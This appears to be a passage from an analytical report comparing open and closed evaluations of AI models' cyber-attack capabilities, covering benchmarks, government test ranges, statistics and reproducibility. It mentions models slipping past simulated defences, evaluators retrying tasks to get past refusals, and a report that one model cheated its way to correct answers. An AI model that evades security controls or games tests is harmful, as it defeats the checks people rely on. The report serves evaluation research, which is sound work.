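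Running an open test can still be expensive. Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each, or roughly $25,000 for three attempts at every flaw. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied credits for their models, though the designers say they did the analysis independently. Anthropic also worked with the designers to test Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale, so the test's most striking result depended on a developer's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists ExploitBench scores, but it copies them from the benchmark's leaderboard, so its list is not a second measurement.

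### Cybench, CyberGym and what they leave out

Cybench, one of the best-known open tests, uses capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. According to *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), it leaves out networks of several machines and therefore much of the work of moving through a company's systems. It is also saturated, so the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, though it can still rank weaker ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of it on the first attempt. Researchers still use Cybench, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026) includes it among four widely used benchmarks.

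CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. It mainly measures whether a model can make a program crash, which leaves out the harder work of turning a crash into control of the program. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview triggered twice as many flaws as it fully exploited. A test that measures only crashes will probably saturate long before models can reliably write exploits.

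*ExploitGym* requires a working exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 target ordinary programs, 185 target V8, and 193 target the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Evaluators can switch individual defences on or off to measure how much each one hinders a model. ExploitGym scores tasks only as pass or fail, so it reveals less than ExploitBench about models that get partway to a working exploit.

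Capture-the-flag tasks can also give partial credit. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested ten models on ten tasks and counted the checkpoints each one reached. The best model averaged 35%. With only ten tasks, one unusually easy or hard task can noticeably change a model's score.

ExploitBench was not yet saturated in the summer of 2026, when the best models that AISI and CAISI tested completed exploits for only about half of its flaws. AgentCyberRange's published scores also look far from saturated, but they come from spring 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to how much GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could still improve on it.

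### Whether AgentCyberRange was the first open set of ranges

MHBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon, probably predates *AgentCyberRange*, which the Fudan group calls "the first open, multi-range evaluation infrastructure" for measuring how well AI systems attack on their own. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe MHBench's 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and say they are releasing them as open source.

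It is less clear when other people could first use MHBench. *AEGIS* (January 2026) reports that MHBench was not publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. By April, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had run their own agents on eight of its networks and described it as open source. At least one outside group was therefore using an open set of ranges two months before AgentCyberRange appeared. The AgentCyberRange paper cites *Incalmo* for its attack agent but leaves MHBench out of its table of existing benchmarks.

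AgentCyberRange's claim to be first is wrong as stated, though a narrower version is plausible. AgentCyberRange adds real web applications, undisclosed flaws and, in some networks, a simulated defender. MHBench, as Singer and colleagues built it, has no defender that responds to the attack.

MHBench also shows that a test can be saturated under one scoring rule but not another. Singer and colleagues built a scaffold in which the model chooses high-level tasks and specialised programs carry them out. With this scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important target in 37 of the 40 networks, which left little room for stronger models to score higher. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead counted every flag in the eight networks they used, and their agent captured 67 of 164, or 41%, within an hour per network. In the best ordinary scaffold, Sonnet 4 captured an important target in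 only 3 of the 40 networks, so anyone who had seen only that score would have badly underestimated the model. Because the environment is open, other groups can look for such underestimates by trying their own scaffolds.

### An open framework for closed tasks

AISI keeps its ranges private but publishes Inspect, the general evaluation framework behind Inspect Cyber. Inspect connects the model to the task, runs the agent and passes the result to the scoring program. Other people can use it for their own tasks. For example, a public package adapts *ExploitBench* to run in Inspect. The package's recommended setting uses Inspect's own agent, while another stays close to the original benchmark so that people can compare results. The package also has hardened versions of the task environments and its own version number, so a reader needs to know which version and setting produced an *ExploitBench*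 score.

Publishing Inspect lets outsiders examine the software that runs an evaluation and use it under similar conditions. But they cannot check the tasks, the target systems or the settings that AISI chose for a particular run. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy was part of the target network, so reading Inspect's code would not have revealed it.

The Fudan group wrote its own toolchain because it found general frameworks poorly suited to running many different commercial agents and checking whether an attack had worked. A government evaluator could use all or part of this toolchain for private ranges, just as a university can run public tasks in Inspect.

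The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) made its framework and 11 of its 15 tasks public and kept the other four tasks private. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it may have seen the public tasks in training. But with only four private tasks, each one changes the private score by 25 percentage points, so a difference could easily be due to chance.

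### How AgentCyberRange compares with AISI's ranges

MHBench has larger networks, but AgentCyberRange is the better match for AISI's ranges because it has defences and a wider variety of tasks.

| | AgentCyberRange | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 networks of 15 to 23 machines | 1 network of about 20 machines | 1 small network with three Windows domains or groups of domains |
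| Planted attack path | yes, through 3 to 6 machines | yes, 32 steps | no |
| Defences | decoys; security software or a simulated defender in some networks | none | hardened settings and automated protection, but nobody watching |
| Budget or running time | 500 steps or 2 hours | 100 million tokens | median successful run of 15.4 or 42.6 hours, depending on the model |

The paper's own comparison lists AgentCyberRange's size as 266 and The Last Ones' as 32, but these numbers count different things. The 266 is the sum of 110 web flaws and all 156 machines, including decoys, while the 32 is the number of steps in one attack. Each AgentCyberRange network is about as large as The Last Ones. AgentCyberRange's advantage is that it has eight networks, so a model's score depends less on whether one network happens to suit it.

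AgentCyberRange also has more active defences than either AISI range. In some networks, an AI defender reacts to suspicious behaviour, such as repeated failed logins. In others, security software removes suspicious files or the machines restart from time to time, so the model must regain access. These defences are fairly simple. The models often got past the security software by altering a blocked file, though they also set off decoys and left warnings in the logs that a human defender might have noticed.

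Open ranges also let other researchers add defences. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Without a defender, their attacker captured every flag, and with the most effective defence it captured none. They argue that defended ranges will take longer to saturate, because better models will improve the defender as well as the attacker. But adding a defender also makes progress harder to measure, since a score could stay the same while both sides improve. Evaluators who want to track attack skill would need to keep the same defender across tests.

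AgentCyberRange differs most from Zero Energy in the kind of network it simulates. It leaves out attacks on Windows domains, the systems that many companies use to manage accounts and machines, whereas the whole goal of Zero Energy is to take over a Windows domain. AgentCyberRange cannot test this skill because its networks consist of containers, which cannot easily run Windows. Containers do make it cheap enough for a university to run, because they fit on one powerful server.

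The time limit is another obstacle, though an easier one to remove. Even the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have cut off every successful run. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens per network in AgentCyberRange, assuming that "M" in the paper's cost column means millions of tokens, which is well under the 100 million that AISI allows in The Last Ones. Anyone with enough money can raise the limits and run the networks again, but a fair comparison would require retesting the older models.

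### Building and maintaining open ranges

Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, worked on AgentCyberRange. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated attack tools, reports that networks of several machines are expensive to build and maintain, and that existing ones are too small and simple to support conclusions about large companies.

Even an unused environment needs maintenance. Programs depend on other software, and when that software changes, a flaw may behave differently or the environment may no longer build. ExploitBench therefore freezes every component it can at a particular date. This keeps results comparable, but the software gradually becomes less like what companies run. AISI has staff who can build a replacement when a range becomes outdated or too easy. A university group may lose its funding or move on to other work, although the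 open code lets someone else take over.

Automation could make new ranges much cheaper to build. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 239 working examples of flawed software, mainly from public collections. AI agents attacked each example to find out what an attacker needs beforehand and what they gain by succeeding. A program then combined the examples into networks in which each successful attack makes the next one possible, and an agent tested each network by attempting the whole attack. Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed. Setting up a candidate and testing it for the first time took 16 minutes on average.

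These networks are less varied than their number suggests, because they contain only 287 different attack paths, each in four different surroundings, and every path runs through three vulnerable machines. Ghanem's doubt that software can reproduce the connections in a real company still applies, because these networks join flaws that happen to fit together. Unlike tests of single flaws, though, they measure whether an attempt can continue past the first machine. Among attempts that got into that machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path.

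## Where open and closed tests have measured the same models

If an open test can replace a closed one, the two should lead to the same conclusions about the same models. Few models have gone through both kinds of test under comparable conditions. The best-documented case is Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together in July 2026 on the public ExploitBench and on AISI's closed range, The Last Ones.

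### Kimi K3 on a public and a closed test

The institutes' ExploitBench score is the share of all milestones a model reached, with 16 milestones for each of the 41 browser flaws. On the 32-step range, they gave each model the usual 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines NIST's published figures with the more exact ExploitBench percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

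| | ExploitBench score | Complete exploits | Average step reached on the range | Complete runs of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest American models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 | – |

The shared ranking alone is only modest evidence that the tests are interchangeable. Two unrelated tests would rank three entries in the same order one time in six, and the top entry here is an average over several models.

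ExploitBench scores also vary more between runs than you would expect from their error bars. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, 3 points lower than its score in the joint assessment two weeks later. If both scores have a standard error of about 0.9 points, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in fifty comparisons, so the setups probably differed. Kimi K3 ranks above GLM-5.2 in either case, leading by 8 or 11 points depending on the run, but two models only 3 points apart could easily have swapped places.

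Government staff ran both tests, so the comparison shows what government experts can find with an open environment, but not what a university or other evaluator outside government would have found. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3's weights, so a university could now repeat part of the work. To include the American models, it would need versions with the developers' filters switched off.

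On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 reached about five of the 16 milestones per flaw on average but never built a complete exploit in 41 tasks, whereas it completed the range in one of ten attempts. The two tests require different skills, but the difference in results could also be due to chance. A model with a 7% chance of success per task would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If a single success were equally likely to occur in any of the 51 attempts across both tests, it would occur on the range about 20% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that Kimi K3 is more reliable on the range than on ExploitBench, though they do show that it can complete the range.

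The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have uneven skills because of how Moonshot AI trained it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit development. The test results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that lagged in attack skills for any other reason. If the explanation is right, a score on one skill would be a poor guide to the others in models trained this way, and evaluators should be especially careful with them.

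### How CAISI puts different tests on one scale

An evaluator with results from several tests needs some way to combine them. CAISI's method gives every model *i* an ability, θᵢ, and every task *j* a difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by 10, which corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 in θ.

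If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds of success are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points above it has ten times those odds, 2.5, and solves the task 2.5 / 3.5 of the time, or about 71%. The same 400 points would raise a 2% success rate to about 17%, and a 90% success rate to about 99%. A wide gap in ability can therefore look small in percentages when a test is nearly saturated or far too hard.

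CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because each task has its own difficulty estimate, CAISI can compare models that attempted different tasks, as long as enough models have attempted both sets. It used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one benchmark from only some of the tasks. An evaluator could in principle use it to put public and private tasks on one scale.

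Ranges are harder to include because the formula works best when each task is a separate trial. The steps of a range come in a fixed order, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 never attempts step 12. CAISI left out the range result when it placed Kimi K3 on its scale, so the US government's overall cyber score for the model came entirely from a public test.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show how well this assumption holds. Besides ExploitBench, CAISI used CTF-Archive, its own public set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a training platform at Arizona State University. The ± values are standard errors.

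| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

GLM-5.2 scores lowest on both tests, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rank in opposite order. GPT-5.5's small lead on CTF-Archive could be luck, but Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is too large to be. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score almost the same on ExploitBench but differ by 22 points on CTF-Archive. No single measure of ability can explain both results, so a combined score hides real differences in what these models are good at.

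AISI's closed tests show a similar split. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on the longest of its short tasks, but the newer version of Mythos Preview did better on the ranges. Results on the public ExploitBench are similar to those on the closed ranges, while results on the public CTF-Archive are similar to those on AISI's closed short tasks. For these two models, the kind of task mattered more than whether it was public.

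Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why people disagreed about how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 compare. Many of the tests first used were nearly saturated, and some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much closer to GPT-5.5. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview well ahead. But the index includes AISI's short tasks and ranges, so it does not independently confirm AISI's results.

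Open tests have ranked models in the same order as closed tests when the gap between the models was wide. When models are close, evaluators first have to decide which skill to rank them on, whether the tests are open or closed.

### How far open-weight models trail

GLM-5.2 provides a better comparison between open and closed tests than Kimi K3 does, because two institutes assessed it separately. CAISI concluded that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI based this estimate on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older public tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. AISI used 70 of its closed short tasks and also found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, at all four levels of difficulty.

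This agreement is more impressive than a shared ranking of three entries, because each institute could have matched GLM-5.2 to any of many earlier models. The institutes also set different token limits. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, while CAISI's limit for CTF-Archive was 1 million "weighted" tokens, which count each token the model writes as one and each token it reads as less than one. GLM-5.2's closest match stayed the same when AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

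Two things probably helped the results agree. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models, although it left every model's refusal training in place. There was little need to do the same for GLM-5.2, which never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

On AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 did less well, getting as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which put it five months behind. On The Last Ones, however, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest model even at that time. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore combines a shorter lag on short tasks with a longer one on ranges. Someone using only CAISI's public benchmarks would have found only the shorter lag.

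AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence here because it has so few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the attack skill or has trouble keeping to a long plan. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short tasks. But short tasks are easier for most models, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is further behind on long ones.

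The two kinds of test can also be compared on GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance, so on this measure an open-weight model from August had caught up with a closed one from April. Anthropic was warning about the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the time, so it had some incentive to report a striking result.

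Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 private scenarios that each require a whole chain of attack steps. The model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Among closed models, Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. This suggests a longer lag than the ExploitBench counts do, though it does not show that the two models are equal. For both GLM models, the lag looks longer on tests that require a whole attack.

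Two other groups have estimated the lag by combining many tests. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that Lyptus Research, a small AI safety organisation, put GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index to estimate how far GLM-5.3 lags.

| Evaluator | Tests | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
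| CAISI | public benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months, going by release dates |
| AISI | closed short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | closed ranges | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | mainly public benchmarks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | public and closed tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates cover different models and months, so the table doesn't show whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag changed over time in its own tests, where open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

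These lags also depend on what the evaluator holds equal. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If each of those attempts has even a small chance of success, the lag in practice could be shorter than the lag at equal tokens.

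### How fast capability grows

AISI's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate) resemble those of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cyber tasks from benchmarks such as InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks, worked with ten professional security experts and published all its data.

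| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | closed | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | closed | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, for the period since 2024 | mainly public | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Lyptus, for the period since 2019 | mainly public | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |

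AISI's estimate fell by 3.3 months over one winter, and its newer estimate is only one month below Lyptus's recent one. The choice of period and the arrival of a few strong models have therefore changed the estimate more than the choice between open and closed tasks has.

A one-month difference still matters for long forecasts. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.7 months would multiply task length by about 34, and one of 5.7 months by about 19. The Lyptus estimate lies outside the range AISI gets by leaving out one model at a time, but that range reflects only the choice of models. The studies also used different tasks, success rates and starting dates.

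Errors in the human times could also affect the rate. If an evaluator overestimates every human time by the same factor, all the results are too high by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. Suppose the true time rises only 6.3-fold (10^0.8) whenever the estimated time rises tenfold. A doubling time of 4.7 months would then become 4.7 / 0.8, or about 5.9 months. Nobody has shown that AISI's estimates contain such an error, but AISI has few measured human times for its longest tasks, which largely determine the results for the newest models.

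Both groups probably underestimate the rate of progress because they limit the tokens a model can use per task, AISI to 2.5 million and Lyptus to 2 million. AISI finds that newer models gain more than older ones from higher limits, so a low fixed limit makes progress look slower than it would if each model had as many tokens as it could use well.

Several other results support a doubling time of roughly four to six months. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, excluding Mythos Preview. An earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), used five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. This study isn't independent support for Lyptus, because Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus, a not-for-profit group in Australia.

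In both main studies, the newest models were above the trend. These were GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Lyptus study, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the AISI study. Epoch's index puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Both open and closed tests therefore indicate that growth had sped up by spring 2026, but they include too few of these newer models to establish a new rate.

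Later results offer less to compare. In December 2026 AISI said it saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI based this on the models that solved its new range rather than on a new doubling time, which its short tasks had become too easy to provide. Up to early 2026, public tasks could replace closed ones to support the claim that capability was doubling about twice a year or faster, but neither kind was precise enough to show whether the doubling time was closer to five months or six.

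### What level a model has reached

Studies can report similar rates of progress but very different levels of capability. In mid-2025, Peters (2025) reported in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human six minutes. At about the same time, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reported a figure of about an hour. If this task length doubles every five months, the tenfold difference equals nearly 17 months of progress.

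The one-hour figure comes from Cyber Apocalypse, a public hacking competition in March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside human teams. Nearly 4,000 teams solved at least one task, so the organisers had records of how long people took. The study measured a task's length by how long the median participant took, and that participant is probably slower than a professional. Peters relied more on estimates of human times, and acknowledged that his human times could be an important reason his results were so much lower than METR's for software.

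The token budget can change the measured level almost as much. When Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the length of task that GPT-5.3 Codex completed half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's estimated rate of progress, models held to the lower limit would take about ten months to improve that much. A level such as "three hours" should therefore be reported with the token budget used to measure it.

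These problems affect closed tests too. AISI's time horizons depend on a token limit, a success rate and a particular set of tasks. Its cyber ranges give more direct evidence of a model's capability level because they test whether the model completes an attack, with no need to convert the result into human hours. AISI and CAISI could therefore state that Kimi K3 was able to attack a small, weakly defended company network.

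No open test could have replaced Zero Energy when the Astra models solved it. AgentCyberRange, the closest published set of ranges, has no Windows domains and too short a time limit. No one could have predicted the result from the rate of progress either. AISI knew its own growth estimates and, as Engadget reports, still expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

For exploit development, however, the two governments used a public test to judge the models' skill. The joint assessment's findings on exploit development came from ExploitBench, and The Last Ones could not have provided them. For complete attacks on company networks, the governments relied on a closed range, and the public results available at the time did not support the same conclusion.

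## Whether others can repeat a result

A second team can repeat an evaluation in three ways. It can rerun the test with the original code and target systems. It can rebuild the test from a published description, as a university might try with AISI's technical report on Zero Energy. Or it can check the same claim with a different test, as CAISI and AISI did when they separately found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6.

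Rerunning the same test is the best way to check a particular score. A rerun can reveal mistakes in how the first team ran the test or added up the results, but it repeats any fault in the tasks. A team that rebuilds the test will probably avoid some of those faults and introduce others, so if its score differs, it is hard to tell whether the model or the rebuilt test is responsible. A different test cannot confirm the original score, but it gives the best support for a general claim about a model, because two unrelated tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

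Outsiders can do all three with an open environment. They cannot rerun a closed one, and a range they rebuild will only loosely resemble the original because the evaluator keeps the solution private.

### What a rerun has to hold fixed

A rerun is a fair check only if the second team uses the same environment version, scaffold, token budget, model, safeguards and number of attempts. Even official evaluators don't always match all of these, which probably explains the 3-point gap between their two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

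An evaluator can publish the environment, the scaffold and the settings, but usually doesn't control the model. If a developer updates a closed-weight model or stops offering it, nobody outside the company can rerun a test of the old version. AISI notes that providers cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that people already use. A university could therefore rerun an open test of GLM-5.2 years from now, but may not be able to rerun one of Claude Opus 4.6.

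Someone with only the public version of a model also cannot repeat a test that AISI ran with the safeguards off.

When the Fudan group tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the networks in *AgentCyberRange*, the model declined to continue in 12 attempts for safety reasons, and the group excluded those attempts from the scores. The group mentions this in a note to the results without hints, which would normally include 24 attempts per model (three at each of eight networks). If all 12 refusals came from those 24, the model's 15% success rate is based on half the usual number of attempts, and counting the refusals as failures would roughly halve that rate.

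Evaluators can leave refusals out of the score if they want to measure a model's skill, or count them as failures if they want to measure how much help a customer could get. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, AISI instead retried them a few times, which was enough to get past the refusals. A team trying to repeat a result needs to know how the first team handled refusals. Even then, it may get more or fewer refusals if the developer has changed the safeguards since the first test.

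### Four scores from three attempts

Publishing the code does not settle how to count the results. GPT-5.5 attempted the 110 web flaws in *AgentCyberRange* three times without hints, and those attempts can produce four different scores:

| Way of counting | Flaws exploited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 21 | 19.1% |
| Average of three attempts | 17.7 | 16.1% |
| At least one success in three | 31 | 28.2% |
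| Success on all three | 5 | 4.5% |

The Fudan group published the first three scores, and the fourth can be calculated from its other figures. The average implies 53 successes in total. The group reports that GPT-5.5 exploited 17 flaws in at least two attempts, which leaves 14 that it exploited only once. To reach 53 successes, it must have exploited 12 of those 17 flaws twice and the other 5 three times.

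Researchers often write "pass@k" for the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and "pass^k" for the share it solves every time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows earlier advice to report both, to run each task several times and to calculate beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. The Fudan group labels its 16.1% "Pass@3 (Avg.)", so a reader could easily compare that figure, instead of the comparable 28.2%, with another benchmark's pass@3.

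A model's results vary between attempts partly because it tries different approaches. On one of the networks, GPT-5.5 first relied on a ready-made attack tool and failed to take over a machine. In another attempt, it wrote its own program and succeeded.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this kind of variation over 60,000 attempts by three models, each in two scaffolds. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. By comparison, GPT-5.5's average lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on the web tasks was 1.5 points. Many benchmarks nevertheless report one run per agent with no measure of uncertainty, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

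### What ten attempts can establish

The uncertainty is greatest on ranges, where each result usually comes from ten or so attempts at a single network. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson method suits small samples. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, it gives:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

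For one success in ten, *p* is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.21 ± 0.19, or about 2% to 40%. The simplest textbook formula would fail on GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve, because it would give a zero-width interval at 100%.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
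| Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The interval for Kimi K3 is slightly narrower than the range of under 1% to about 45% given earlier, which came from a more cautious method.

With intervals this wide, a second team that also makes ten attempts can rarely contradict the first. Even if one team recorded one success and the other six, the difference would not be very surprising, because if the true success rate were the same for both, seven successes would be split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. Ten more attempts are much more useful for confirming that a model can do something, because one further success is enough.

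Running four times as many attempts would make the interval about half as wide. Four successes in 40 attempts give an interval of 4% to 23%. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, 40 attempts would cost about $3,400. That is affordable, but fitting them into a short period of access before a model's release may be hard.

These intervals account only for chance. Zero Energy's misconfigured router affected every run on the range, so more runs would have narrowed the interval without revealing the error.

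### How CAISI checks its own setup

An evaluator can look for errors in its setup by reproducing someone else's published score. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A damaged copy of the model or a badly wrong setting would probably have lowered that score. But the check is little help in finding errors in the setup for cyber tasks, because a model can answer science questions without using tools or working through a long series of actions.

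On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the scaffold and the token budget. This is good evidence that publishing the tasks does not guarantee matching scores, even for an experienced evaluator. CAISI's comparisons between models may still hold, because it gives every model the same scaffold and budget.

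CAISI also reached a different conclusion from DeepSeek about how capable V4 Pro was, even though it had reproduced one of the company's scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them private, and found it closer to a model released eight months earlier. Both may have reported their scores accurately, since the choice of tests can account for the difference. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results, but it gives outsiders no way to check this.

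### The joint tests of 2025

Several governments have tried running the same cyber tests together. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes an exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, which published its results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

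For the cyber part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). To make sure their setups matched, they began with baseline runs that gave each model ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then changed some settings, one at a time, to see how much each one affected the results.

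The choice of test affected success rates the most. With standard prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success. But without the tool for running Python programs, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and Model F used 120 times as many. Under a tighter token limit, removing that tool could easily have turned successes into failures.

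Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this result may not apply to more capable models. Later results on AISI's ranges support the warning, since Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Even with every setting held fixed, the models' results varied between attempts at the same task. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and Model E did so for 39. Two institutes that each made one attempt per task would have got different results on many tasks, even if their overall scores had been close.

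The uncertainty in the overall scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This supports AISI's practice of averaging five attempts on its short tasks. It does not mean that five attempts are enough on a range, where there are no other tasks to average over.

The exercise shows that institutes can align their setups when the tasks are public and the models are open-weight. They also had shared code, CAISI's published version of Cybench. But the purpose was to study testing methods, and the institutes used the baseline runs to align their setups, so no institute independently checked another's score.

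It also shows why a reader may need more than a summary. According to the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E's scores fell at higher temperatures and Model F's barely changed. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account, repeats the swapped version. The detailed version is more likely to be right because two separate analyses in the report support it, but a reader would need the underlying results to be sure.

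### Checking a closed result without publishing the tasks

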